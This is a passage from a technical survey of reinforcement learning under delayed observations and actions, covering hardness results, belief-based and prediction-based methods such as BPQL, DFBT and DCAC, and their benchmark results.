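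Liotet and colleagues derive two simpler versions of the bound. If the state moves by at most $L_T$ per step on average, the loss is at most $2dL_TL_QL_\pi/(1-\gamma)$. This version grows linearly with the delay, but it does not vanish in a deterministic environment, even though the state is predictable there. The second version replaces $\sigma$ with twice the average standard deviation of the belief, so it does vanish in a deterministic environment. It is also close to the best possible, because they construct environments in which every delayed policy loses at least $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$ (here $\pi$ is the number) times the same product of smoothness constants and standard deviation, compared with 2 times in the upper bound.

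These bounds are weak when the expert switches abruptly between actions, like a driver who steers hard left on one side of a line and hard right on the other. Liotet and colleagues therefore suggest that a smoother expert may be better for a delayed agent to imitate, even if that expert gets less reward when there is no delay.

Without smoothness, a bound on the loss from delay can be too large to be informative. *Blind Decision Making* (Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2020) studies an agent that picks the action with the highest expected value under its belief, assuming that it will see the state from the next step on. The paper bounds the agent's loss by $\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(1-\frac{1}{|A|}\right)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 50, but the agent's total discounted reward can never exceed 10. The bound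 also doesn't depend on the length of the delay, so it is the same for one step as for 100.

### Why planning is hard

Walsh and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether, for a given MDP, delay and starting point, there is a policy whose expected discounted reward reaches a given threshold. A polynomial-time method for solving this planning problem would yield one for every problem in NP, a large class that includes many scheduling and logic problems. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

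A small game based on 3-SAT shows where the difficulty comes from. 3-SAT is the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. An example of a clause is "$x_1$ or not $x_4$ or $x_7$". In the game, the environment draws one clause at random, and the agent sets the variables one at a time. The agent earns 1 at the end if its choices satisfy the clause.

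An agent without delay sees which clause it has to satisfy and always wins. If observations arrive only after the game is over, the agent has to choose one assignment for all the clauses, and it is certain to win only if that assignment satisfies every one of them. Deciding whether the agent can expect a reward of 1 therefore also decides whether the 3-SAT formula is satisfiable. The environment stays small because its state only has to record the clause, which variable comes next, and whether the clause is already satisfied. If a satisfying assignment exists, the delayed agent can still earn the full reward, but finding a plan that does so is as hard as solving 3-SAT.

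Walsh and colleagues' proof uses the general form of this situation, the unobservable MDP, in which the agent sees no intermediate states and must choose all its actions in advance. They convert an unobservable problem with $|S|$ states and $k$ steps into a delayed one with a delay of $k$ and $k + k|S| + 1$ states. The first $k$ states are dummies that fill the time before the agent's choices take effect. The next $k|S|$ states are copies of the original states, one for each time step, with rewards scaled up to cancel the discounting. The last is a state without reward in which the agent remains. Because of the delay, the agent has chosen all its actions before any useful observation arrives.

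They also prove that the smallest ordinary MDP equivalent to a delayed one can need on the order of $|A|^k$ states. This holds even if NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, so no choice of augmented state avoids this growth in the worst case. In their experiments, planning with the augmented state became infeasible beyond a delay of five.

Settling for a good plan instead of the best one does not make planning easy in general. Burago, De Rougemont and Slissenko (1996), in *On the complexity of partially observed Markov decision processes*, show that in an unobservable MDP even a very weak approximation to the best strategy is NP-hard to construct. Lee and Jamieson restate the result for a problem with $n$ states, $n$ steps and known transition probabilities, where it is NP-hard to tell whether the best achievable value is 1 or is less than $e^{-\sqrt{n}}$, which is about 0.00005 for $n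 = 100$.

Repeating the clause game suggests how the two cases can differ so much. Suppose the agent must win 500 rounds in a row, each with a clause drawn at random from the list of 50. If no assignment satisfies all 50 clauses, any assignment fails at least one of them, so the chance of winning every round is at most $0.98^{500}$, or about 0.00004. If a satisfying assignment exists, the agent can win every round with certainty.

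Lee and Jamieson conclude that planning time exponential in the delay is apparently unavoidable. NP-hardness makes a polynomial-time method unlikely but does not rule one out. This result concerns only computation; delay has a milder effect on how much data an agent needs to learn an unknown environment.

### Cases that stay easy

In the hardness proofs, the delay grows with the size of the problem. With a fixed delay of two steps, for example, the augmented MDP has $|S||A|^2$ states, and standard methods solve it in polynomial time. The two-state example is easy at any delay because the agent's actions don't influence the state. The agent only has to compute its belief and pick the action with the highest expected reward at each step.

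Walsh and colleagues prove that finite deterministic problems take polynomial time too, since the agent can compute its current state and then use the undelayed policy. They extend the idea to "mildly stochastic" environments, in which every action has one outcome with probability at least $1-\delta$. Treating that outcome as certain gives the value of the delayed problem to within

$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

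With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10. The bound on the error is 0.9 if $\delta = 0.01$, but 9 at the corridor robot's slip rate of 0.1, which makes it almost uninformative. This bound doesn't depend on the delay length either, seemingly because the total is counted from the last observed state, so discounting shrinks any loss from the agent's new decisions.

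For continuous states, Walsh and colleagues assume that random noise shifts each transition by at most $\Delta$ and that the value changes by at most $C_V$ per unit of distance. Ignoring the noise then causes an error of at most $2\gamma C_V\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Continuous problems usually need approximation even without delay, and that approximation adds its own error and computing time.

Burago and colleagues studied a related problem in which observations are ambiguous instead of late. If only a fixed number of states can look alike, finding the exact optimum is still NP-hard, but they found that it can be approximated in polynomial time. This result does not carry over directly to delay, because the number of states an agent might be in can multiply with every step it has not yet seen.

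## Predicting the current state from an old observation

An agent that can predict its current state can act as if it had no delay, so it doesn't have to plan over augmented states. Walsh and colleagues introduced the simplest such method, Model Based Simulation, in 2007 and published it again in a journal article, *Learning and planning in environments with delayed feedback* (2009). Delayed-Q uses the same approach with a neural network as its model.

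### Rolling the old state forward

For an observation delay of $d$, Model Based Simulation works as follows:

1. Learn a one-step model, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Late observations do not prevent this, because the agent knows the delay and can match each arriving state to the action that produced it.
2. Simplify the model by treating the most likely outcome of each action as certain. If states are continuous, use the average outcome instead.
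3. Find the best policy for this simplified problem, ignoring the delay.
4. Start from the last observed state and apply the $d$ pending actions in the simplified model, one after another.
5. Take the action that the policy recommends for the resulting state.

If a robot in the corridor last observed cell 2 and has two "right" commands pending, it predicts that it is in cell 4, on the dock, and stays there.

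In small environments, Walsh and colleagues learn the model with R-max, an algorithm that encourages exploration by assigning the highest possible reward to any action the agent has not tried often enough. In a continuous environment such as Mountain Car, dividing positions and speeds into a grid can make a deterministic problem look random, because two cars in the same grid cell may end up in different cells after the same action. Walsh and colleagues therefore predict the state in continuous space and use the grid only to look up the action.

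The experiments compared Model Based Simulation with several alternatives on four tasks, over 200 episodes of at most 300 steps. One task was a W-shaped maze whose only exit is at the top of the middle branch. There, Model Based Simulation quickly reached the optimum at every delay up to ten steps. Agents that used only the last observation tended to run back and forth between the outer branches, and at long delays even the best of them did worse than random movement. An agent that learned the one-step model and planned over the augmented states did as well as Model Based Simulation, but it was limited to delays of at most five steps.

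In the second maze, which was slippery, actions worked with probability 0.7 and otherwise moved the agent in one of the other three directions. Model Based Simulation still matched the augmented planner and beat every other method. This result does not follow from the theory, because Walsh and colleagues' error bound for mildly stochastic environments was already almost uninformative at the corridor robot's slip rate and is three times as large here. The method probably did well because a slip in a maze leaves the agent close to where it expected to be, so a wrong prediction usually adds only a few steps.

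In Mountain Car, with delays of up to 20 steps, Model Based Simulation was again the best method, but a learner that ignored the delay came close at many delays because a single action changes the car's motion very little. In the last task, Puddle World, the agent crosses a plane with noisy movements and is penalized for entering puddles. Model Based Simulation clearly beat the agents that used only the last observation, at delays of up to 25 steps. It also beat some of the augmented learners on the two continuous tasks, but part of that lead came from learning the dynamics faster rather than from handling delay, since it beat them even with no delay.

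### When one predicted state is not enough

Suppose the current state is L with probability 0.6 and R with probability 0.4. An action pays +1 in L and −10 in R, and waiting pays 0. An agent that treats the likeliest state as certain assumes L and acts, for an average payoff of

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-10) = -3.4.$$

The agent should wait unless the probability of L is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. A single predicted state doesn't show whether the probability is above this threshold, because the prediction is "L" at both 51 and 99 percent. Averaging the states does not help either. If a car is about to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average of its two possible positions is inside the obstacle.

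The remedy is to use the whole belief. Yao and colleagues do this with Stochastic Model Based Simulation, the third method in their comparison. It learns a model that gives probabilities, runs the pending actions through it 50 times with random outcomes, and so obtains 50 possible current states. It then scores each action $a$ by

$$\text{mean of } q^*(s, a) - \alpha \times \text{standard deviation of } q^*(s, a)$$

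over these states, where $q^*(s,a)$ is the best total reward that an agent without delay could expect after taking $a$ in $s$. The second term penalises risky actions. Yao and colleagues gave it little weight ($\alpha = 0.01$). In the example above, this agent would wait.

On the road through the swamp, the method beat Delayed-Q in every setting, but it beat the augmented learner only at the longest delay (20 steps) with the strongest storm. It had the best overall record in Cartpole, a noisy pole-balancing task, and did about as well as Delayed-Q in Frozen Lake and Puddle World. Yao and colleagues trained five models per setting and averaged only the best four.

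Averaging $q^*$ over the belief also has a flaw, because $q^*$ is calculated as if the delay ended after the next action. Suppose an agent can take a payment of 0.5 or enter a game in which it has to name the result of a fair coin toss, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. An agent without delay sees the coin and always wins, so $q^*$ for entering is 1. A delayed agent that relies on this value enters, has to guess, and wins nothing on average, so it should have taken the 0.5. To choose correctly, the agent needs values that account for future delay, which planning over augmented states computes.

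### Copying an expert that sees the present

An agent can also skip the prediction and learn directly what an expert would do if it observed the current state. DIDA, a 2022 method by Liotet and colleagues, takes this approach. It requires an environment without delay, usually a simulator, in which to train the expert first.

The delayed agent then learns from the expert. The training program records recent states and actions, so at every step it can construct the augmented state that a delayed agent would have had. It stores this augmented state with the action the expert would take in the true current state, and trains a neural network to predict the action from the augmented state. In the first round, the expert controls the environment. After that, the delayed agent takes control and the expert only labels each step with the right action, because an agent trained only on the expert's runs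 never learns to recover from its mistakes. The resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task.

A perfectly trained imitator behaves as if it drew a state from its belief and copied what the expert would do there. Liotet and colleagues bounded this agent's loss. In the example with L and R, the expert acts in L and waits in R, so the imitator acts 60 percent of the time and loses 2.04 on average.

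Liotet and colleagues tested DIDA at a delay of five steps on Pendulum, where the agent swings a pendulum upright, and on four locomotion and reaching tasks in MuJoCo. They compared it with versions of two standard algorithms, TRPO and SAC, that used either the last observation or the full augmented state. The other baselines were two methods that predict or encode the current state and, on Pendulum only, SARSA and dSARSA. DIDA learned faster than every baseline on every task, except on Pendulum, where augmented SAC learned about as fast. Counting the steps used to train the expert, DIDA came close to its final score within 250,000 steps on Pendulum and 500,000 on the MuJoCo tasks. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, it scored higher than the other delayed agents but far below the expert. Liotet and colleagues published these scores only as curves.

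In the MuJoCo experiments, SAC updated its networks only once every 50 steps to save time, which may have hurt augmented SAC's performance. DCAC, a strong competitor, was left out because it took more than 50 times as long to run.

In another test, the delayed trader exchanged euros and dollars once a minute, with orders executed ten seconds late. The expert it imitated had learned from 2016 and 2017 prices. On 2019 prices, the delayed trader made a profit after the spread between buying and selling prices but before fees, and it beat the expert for part of the year. Liotet and colleagues suggest that the expert had overfitted its training data and that imitation reduced this overfitting.

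These results are now dated, but the approach is still useful where a simulator without delay exists. Its main weakness is that the imitating policy won't learn to be cautious about what it can't observe, because the expert it copies never needs to be.

### Judging states, acting on augmented states

*Belief Projection-Based Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced BPQL, the method on which Lee and colleagues later built their merging of augmented states. BPQL relies on the agent knowing $s_t$ by the time it trains on that step, even though it doesn't know $s_t$ when it acts at time $t$.

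BPQL has two networks. The *actor* chooses actions and takes the full augmented state as input. The *critic* estimates the total reward that follows an action, and it takes only the true state as input, once that is known. The critic therefore has a much easier job than one that has to learn a separate value for each augmented state. The value of an augmented state is then approximately the critic's estimate averaged over the belief:

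$$Q(x_t, a) \approx \sum_s b(s \mid x_t)\, Q_\beta(s, a).$$

The agent doesn't need to compute this belief, because the same augmented state sometimes leads to one true state and sometimes to another, and training on many such cases averages over them.

BPQL handles both earlier examples. The critic learns that the action's reward is +1 in L and −10 in R, and the actor learns to wait because it can't distinguish L from R. In the coin game, the critic's estimate for entering depends on the delayed actor's later guesses, so it is 0 and the agent takes the payment. However, the critic ignores any difference between augmented states that share a belief, as merging by belief does.

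Kim and colleagues compared BPQL with three versions of SAC at delays of 3, 6 and 9 steps. One ignored the delay, one used the augmented state for both networks, and one, Delayed-SAC, predicted the current state as Delayed-Q does. The average scores after a million steps, over five runs, include these:

| Delay | Method | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | SAC, ignoring the delay | −276 | 672 | 291 |
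| 3 | Delayed-SAC | 4,183 | 4,463 | 2,822 |
| 3 | Augmented SAC | 6,054 | 3,453 | 2,733 |
| 3 | BPQL | 8,100 | 4,539 | 2,923 |
| 9 | SAC, ignoring the delay | −294 | 26 | 69 |
| 9 | Delayed-SAC | 1,764 | 3 | 514 |
| 9 | Augmented SAC | 1,297 | 1,563 | 1,498 |
| 9 | BPQL | 5,888 | 4,104 | 2,993 |

BPQL's lead was small at a delay of 3, except on HalfCheetah, and large at a delay of 9. It scored highest on Swimmer at every delay. The choice of method mattered less on the two easiest tasks, InvertedPendulum and Reacher. Augmented SAC reached a perfect 1,000 on InvertedPendulum at delays of 6 and 9, slightly above BPQL, and all three methods that accounted for the delay scored about the same on Reacher.

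Kim and colleagues also tested whether augmented SAC's networks were too small for its longer input. Larger networks made no significant difference, which supports their view that the obstacle is the size of the augmented state space. In Lunar Lander, where the agent chooses among four actions, BPQL scored 245 at a delay of 10, while Delayed-Q and Delayed-SAC scored −84 and −72. At delays of 3 and 5, however, Delayed-SAC scored slightly higher than BPQL.

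In 2024, Wu and colleagues generalised this idea in a method called ADRL. The learner trains on both the task with its real delay and an auxiliary version with a shorter delay, which has far fewer augmented states. It uses value estimates from the auxiliary task to guide learning in the original one. BPQL appears to be the special case in which the auxiliary delay is zero.

*Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) restates Wu and colleagues' bound on the average difference between the short-delay and long-delay values. This difference is at most $\gamma L_Q/(1-\gamma)$ times the average distance between the actions the two policies choose, where $L_Q$ limits how sharply the value changes with the action. A very short auxiliary delay makes values easy to learn, but those values are a poor guide when an agent with old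 information should act quite differently from one with newer information.

The ADRL scores below come from *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025), which compared methods on MuJoCo tasks with delays of 8, 32 and 128 steps.

### How prediction errors compound

Predicting the current state step by step is risky because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose the learned model is off by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, and a difference between two states grows by a factor of at most $L$ per step. If the prediction is off by $e_k$ after $k$ steps, then

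$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_d \le \frac{1-L^d}{1-L}\,\varepsilon.$$

For $L = 1$, the bound is $d\varepsilon$. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* proves that an agent relying on such predictions can lose this much times a constant that measures how sharply values change with the state. This is in addition to what the agent loses because the state is uncertain.

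The bound depends heavily on $L$. In multiples of $\varepsilon$, it comes to:

| Delay | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.7 | 8 | 11.4 |
| 32 | 9.7 | 32 | 201 |
| 128 | 10 | 128 | about 2 million |

The paper describes this growth as exponential, but that is true only if $L$ is above 1. Small errors about where a ball started shrink as it rolls to the bottom of a bowl, so the prediction error levels off, but small errors about the state of a walking robot grow when it is about to fall. Delayed-SAC's results on Walker2d fit the second case, with a score of 4,463 at a delay of 3 and 1 at a delay of 6.

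### Forecasting in one go

The alternative is to predict all the unseen states at once, without feeding predictions back into the model, so an error in the prediction for step 5 does not enter the prediction for step 6. The 2025 method, DFBT, trains a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) to do this. The transformer takes the last observed state and the pending actions as input, and has a separate output for each of the $d$ steps since that observation. It learns from trajectories recorded without delay, which include the true states for comparison.

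In theory, direct forecasting replaces the growing error with a single term, $\varepsilon_{\text{direct}}$, which is the largest error of any of the $d$ outputs. This term does not contain the delay explicitly, but it can still grow with the delay, because a forecast 128 steps ahead may well be worse than one 8 steps ahead. The paper proves that direct forecasting has the better guarantee if $\varepsilon_{\text{direct}}$ is no larger than the compounded error, a condition that has to be tested empirically. In tests on logged data from HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, DFBT's error grew much more slowly with the delay than the errors of three earlier predictors.

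The agent then uses SAC on the predicted current state, but its critic update sums the rewards of eight steps and uses DFBT's prediction for the state at the end of them. The scores below are scaled so that random actions score 0 and SAC without delay scores 1. "Best earlier predictor" is the highest score among DATS, D-Dreamer and D-SAC, which also act on a prediction of the current state.

| Task | Delay | Augmented SAC | BPQL | ADRL | Best earlier predictor | DFBT |
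|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | 128 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Hopper | 8 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Hopper | 32 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Hopper | 128 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Walker2d | 8 | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
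| Walker2d | 32 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Walker2d | 128 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

At a delay of 8, BPQL or ADRL had the highest score on each of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. DFBT led on all three only at a delay of 128, which is about one second in Hopper and Walker2d and more than six seconds in HalfCheetah. It still lost most of the undelayed performance at that delay. At a delay of 32, DFBT also scored highest on Pusher (1.04), Reacher (0.93) and Swimmer (1.01).

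The comparison with BPQL and ADRL is not quite even, because only DFBT had learned from a large set of logged trajectories beforehand. When DFBT learned its forecasts only during the task, its scores at a delay of 32 fell to between 0.09 and 0.11, far below BPQL's. When it learned from the logs first and continued learning during the task, it reached 0.84 on Hopper and 0.96 on Walker2d. Good logs therefore seem to matter at least as much as the forecasting method.

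As described in the paper, DFBT's input includes the rewards from steps whose states the agent has not yet seen. A real agent would have these rewards only if they arrived before the states. They would help DFBT a lot in running tasks, where the reward depends on speed, and the other methods may not have had them.

It is also unclear how much of DFBT's lead over earlier predictors comes from forecasting in one go. The paper counts D-SAC as a step-by-step method, but in its timing test D-SAC, like DFBT, took about 4 milliseconds per decision at every delay, while the computing time of DATS and D-Dreamer rose with the delay. This suggests that D-SAC does not forecast step by step either, yet it scored as poorly as DATS and D-Dreamer.

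### Training on logs without delay

DFBT uses logged data for its forecasts but still learns to act by trial and error under delay. Zhan and colleagues study an agent that can't practise before deployment. It learns only from logs of a simulator or an older controller, recorded without delay, and must then control a machine with delay. Control engineers have used a related idea since Smith introduced his predictor in 1957. They tune a controller on a model without delay, and the predictor estimates the machine's present output while the machine runs.

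Learning from fixed logs has a well-known difficulty. The learner can't try out an action that the logs don't contain, so it may wrongly assign it a high value and never find out. Zhan and colleagues' method, DT-CORL, therefore penalises actions that differ from the logged ones. A transformer predicts the current state $\hat s$ from the augmented state, the policy picks an action $\hat a$ for it, and training maximises the average of

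$$Q(\hat s, \hat a) - \alpha\,\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2,$$

where $a$ is the logged action. It is simple to construct the augmented states, because the logs contain every state and action in order.

Zhan and colleagues train the transformer and the policy together, instead of training the transformer first, freezing it, and then applying a standard method for logged data. They argue that separate training leads the policy to treat predictions as exact and drift towards actions for which the transformer is unreliable. In Hopper, separate training gave an average score of 92.1 at a delay of 4 and 68.3 at a delay of 16, while joint training gave 101.2 and 98.5. A score of 100 is roughly that of an expert without delay.

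Zhan and colleagues also applied CQL and IQL, two standard methods for logged data, to the transformer's predictions. With logs from a moderately skilled controller, DT-CORL scored 86.8 on Walker2d at a delay of 16, while CQL scored 39.2. On HalfCheetah, DT-CORL's score fell from 47.4 at a delay of 4 to 6.4 at a delay of 16, so predicting the current state didn't make up for the delay on every task. CQL scored slightly higher than DT-CORL in a few cases with short delays.

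The remaining tests used AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must reach a goal, and tasks for a simulated robotic hand. In the simplest maze, DT-CORL scored 83.3, 76.7 and 40.0 at delays of 4, 8 and 16, while CQL with the augmented state scored 72.3, 44.0 and 12.7. In the two larger mazes, no method scored above 10 at any delay. In the hand tasks, which were rotating a pen, opening a door and using a hammer, DT-CORL had the highest average at every delay from 4 to 16. The online method with direct forecasting scored zero in all the mazes, as expected, because it was designed to learn by acting under delay.

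### Delay from the agent's own computing

An execution delay can include the time the agent takes to choose its action. Ramstedt and Pal (2019) modeled this in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has one time step to choose each action, and its previous action remains in effect while it computes. The action chosen from $s_t$ therefore has an execution delay of one step, and the agent needs the pair $(s_t, a_{t-1})$ as its state. Ramstedt and Pal showed that standard algorithms are suboptimal under these conditions and proposed a version of actor-critic learning that did better than SAC.

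Predicting the current state takes computing time, so a slow predictor adds to the delay it is meant to compensate for. Zhan and colleagues compared three kinds of model for predicting up to 16 steps ahead in Hopper. A group of small networks took 70 milliseconds and became inaccurate at longer range. A diffusion model, which refines its prediction over many rounds, was accurate but took 665 milliseconds. A transformer was also accurate and took 22 milliseconds.

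One step in Hopper lasts 8 milliseconds, according to Kim and colleagues. At these speeds, the transformer would add about three steps of delay and the diffusion model about 83. Benchmark scores don't normally reflect this delay, because the simulator pauses while the network computes. On a real machine, the agent would have to predict further ahead to cover its computing time, and a rough but fast prediction could be better than an accurate one that arrives too late.

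DFBT's speed advantage also depends on the delay. At a delay of 8 in HalfCheetah, DATS took 1.1 milliseconds per decision and DFBT took 4.2. At a delay of 128, DATS took 15 milliseconds and D-Dreamer 26.5, while DFBT still took about 4.2. All of these times fit within HalfCheetah's 50-millisecond steps, but D-Dreamer's 26.5 milliseconds would span more than three steps in Hopper.

Large robot models often need longer than one time step to choose an action, so many produce a *chunk*, a short sequence of upcoming actions, at once. The robot pauses between movements if it waits for each new chunk. If it instead computes the next chunk while moving, the new chunk may not fit the old one, and the robot jerks when it switches.

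*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) addresses this with real-time chunking, which starts generating the next chunk of actions while the robot carries out the current one. The method fixes the pending actions, which the robot will have completed by the time the new chunk is ready, and generates the rest to follow on from them. It needs no retraining. In 12 simulated tasks and six real tasks with a two-armed robot, including lighting a match, it let the robot work faster and remained reliable under considerable delay.

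Real-time chunking makes the new movement consistent with the pending actions, but it doesn't predict what the rest of the scene will look like when that movement begins. If someone moves the matchbox while the robot is computing its next movement, that movement may miss the matchbox even if it is smooth.

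## Random delays and observations that arrive out of order

When the observation delay is constant, one observation arrives at every step and the agent knows how old it is. With random delays, no observation arrives at some steps, several arrive at others, and an older observation can arrive after a newer one. Most methods assume that observations are time-stamped, so the agent can tell which step each one belongs to.

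### Six steps in the corridor

Suppose the corridor robot's observations take between zero and three steps to arrive. The robot starts in cell 1 and has to reach the dock in cell 4. Its wheels slip on the second move. The observations of steps 0 to 4 arrive after 0, 2, 3, 1 and 1 steps, respectively.

| Step | What arrives | Newest state seen | Steps since last arrival | Pending actions | Belief about the current cell | Action chosen | True cell (unseen) |
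|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 1 (step 0) | cell 1 (step 0) | 0 | none | cell 1: 1 | right | 1 |
| 1 | nothing | cell 1 (step 0) | 1 | right | cell 2: 0.90, cell 1: 0.10 | right | 2 |
| 2 | nothing | cell 1 (step 0) | 2 | right, right | cell 3: 0.81, cell 2: 0.18, cell 1: 0.01 | right | 2 |
| 3 | cell 2 (step 1) | cell 2 (step 1) | 0 | right, right | cell 4: 0.81, cell 3: 0.18, cell 2: 0.01 | stay | 3 |
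| 4 | cell 3 (step 3) | cell 3 (step 3) | 0 | stay | cell 3: 1 | right | 3 |
| 5 | cell 2 (step 2), cell 3 (step 4) | cell 3 (step 4) | 0 | right | cell 4: 0.90, cell 3: 0.10 | stay | 4 |

At step 3 the robot stays because it is probably on the dock, but it is one cell short. It finds this out at step 4, when the observation of step 3 arrives before that of step 2. The observation of step 2 arrives at step 5 and shows when the wheels slipped. The robot can use it to learn how often they slip, but not to choose its next action, because it already knows a more recent position.

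### What the augmented state contains

If the newest state the agent has seen is from step $n$ and the last arrival was $w$ steps ago, the augmented state is

$$x_t = (s_n,\ a_n,\ \ldots,\ a_{t-1},\ w).$$

The list of pending actions grows while the agent waits and shrinks when a newer state arrives. Its length, $t-n$, is the age of the newest observed state.

The waiting time $w$ helps the agent predict when it will next receive an observation. Suppose the newest state is five steps old. If it has just arrived, it took five steps, so the connection is probably slow. If it arrived four steps ago, it took one step, and the connection seems to have failed since then. The pending actions and the belief are the same in both cases, but the wait for new information may be much longer in one than in the other. If each delay is independent of the others, $w$ adds nothing, because the number of pending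 actions already shows how long each missing observation has been on its way.

A standard neural network needs an input of fixed length, so *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2020) always gives it the last $K$ actions, where $K$ is the largest possible total delay, along with the current observation and execution delays. Without the delay values, the network can't determine which of these actions the observation already reflects. Suppose the robot sees "cell 2" and its last three actions were all "right". It is probably in cell 3 if the observation is one step old, and probably on the dock if it is two steps old.

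### Using observations in order

Some models require the agent to use observations in the order the environment produced them. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which the agent can use a state only after it has received and used all earlier ones, and it moves on by at most one state per step. Under this rule, the corridor robot would ignore the observation of cell 3 at step 4, because the observation of step 2 was still missing. At step 5 it would act on the state of step 2, although it had already received that of step 4.

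An agent that follows this rule can never reduce its lag, because a new state appears at every step and the agent uses only one per step. Its lag therefore always equals the longest delay so far. If delays of one to five steps are equally likely, the lag reaches five after five observations on average.

Lee and colleagues support the rule with an experiment on InvertedPendulum. An agent that used states in their original order performed better and learned more stably than one that used them in order of arrival, and the difference grew with the maximum delay. But the second agent treated a late state as if it were the newest. An agent can avoid this mistake without waiting by comparing time stamps and discarding any state older than the newest it has, as Ramstedt and colleagues' agent does.

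Discarding late observations is safe only if each observation shows the whole state. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that see only part of it. One of the paper's examples amounts to a lamp that switches on or off whenever a fair coin lands heads. The agent sees the tosses but not the lamp. If one toss is missing, the agent can only guess whether the lamp is on, however many later tosses it has seen, so it needs the missing toss even if that toss arrives last.

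### Resampling past trajectories

Ramstedt and colleagues developed DCAC (Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic), which changes how an agent learns from stored experience when its observation and execution delays are random. If the total delay is five steps, the agent's new action has no effect on the next five observations and rewards. SAC's usual update uses only the next step, so it pairs each action with a reward the action could not have influenced.

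Looking further ahead is difficult because the stored trajectories come from older versions of the policy, which chose different actions. Because of the delay, however, all the observations and rewards in a fragment of up to five steps result from actions the agent sent before the fragment began. DCAC can therefore replace the actions chosen during the fragment with those the current policy would choose, and keep the recorded observations and rewards. Ramstedt and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to collecting a new fragment with the current policy, as long as the total delay at the $t$-th step of the fragment is at least $t$. When delays are random, DCAC ends the fragment before the first step that violates this condition.

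The learner then adds up the recorded rewards over the $n$ steps of the fragment and uses its value estimate only for what follows. This multiplies the bias of the estimate by $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, five steps reduce the bias by only about 5 percent. DCAC's advantage probably comes more from linking actions to rewards they could affect than from this reduction.

For their main test, Ramstedt and colleagues measured WiFi delays between a computer and a flying robot and applied them to MuJoCo tasks with time steps of 20 milliseconds. Some messages took up to a second, but newer messages almost always overtook those that took more than 80 milliseconds. DCAC clearly beat SAC and an earlier real-time method, both of which used the same augmented states as DCAC. It was the only method that did not get stuck with a poor policy on HalfCheetah, but all three failed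 on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot.

DCAC did much worse in later tests with longer delays. Lee and colleagues scaled scores so that a random policy scores 0 and SAC without delay scores 1. DCAC's average over six tasks was 0.63 when the maximum delay was 5 steps, 0.26 at 10 and 0.03 at 20. Karamzade and colleagues found that DCAC's score in Hopper fell from 2,395 with delays of 0 to 10 steps to 6 with delays of 0 to 20. Resampling gives the agent better data, but the agent still has to learn over the full set of augmented states.

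### Actions that overtake each other

Constant observation and execution delays are equivalent, but random ones differ in what the agent knows. The agent can tell how old an observation is from its time stamp, but it usually doesn't know when an action it sends will take effect. *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* assumes that the agent observes the delay $z_t$ before choosing its action at step $t$, so it does know. The paper justifies this assumption with the example of communication networks, which can control delay by adjusting transmission power.

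At each step, the environment carries out the most recently chosen action that is due. The agent chose this action at step

$$\tau_t = \max\{t' : t' + z_{t'} \le t\}.$$

In the paper's example, the actions chosen at steps 0 to 4 have delays of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3, so they are due at steps 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7. The environment carries out $a_1$ at step 5 and drops $a_0$. It carries out $a_2$ at step 6 and $a_4$ at step 7, dropping $a_3$. If no newer action is due at step 8, it repeats $a_4$.

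The paper's algorithm, DEZ, works out which actions the environment will carry out before the new one takes effect. It then uses a learned model to predict the state at that point, as Delayed-Q does, and chooses the new action by tree search, which compares many simulated continuations. DEZ builds on EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games from relatively little data.

The experiments covered 15 Atari games with maximum delays of 5, 15 and 25 steps. At every step, the delay rose by one with probability 0.2, fell by one with probability 0.2, and otherwise stayed the same. In 42 of the 45 settings, DEZ had a higher average score than both Delayed-Q and a version of EfficientZero that ignored the delay. Delayed-Q again used the game itself as its model, but it had far less training data than the million samples used in its original experiments. DEZ needed 130,000 samples. The paper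 left out learners with augmented states on the grounds that they were infeasible at these delays. In further tests with maximum delays of 35 and 45, DEZ had trouble learning Asterix but learned Hero about as well as with shorter delays.

These delays suit DEZ because they never fall by more than one step at a time, so a later action is never due before an earlier one. DEZ can therefore always predict exactly what the environment will do before its new action takes effect. If the delay could drop from 15 to 2 in one step, a later action could take effect before the pending ones and make the prediction wrong.

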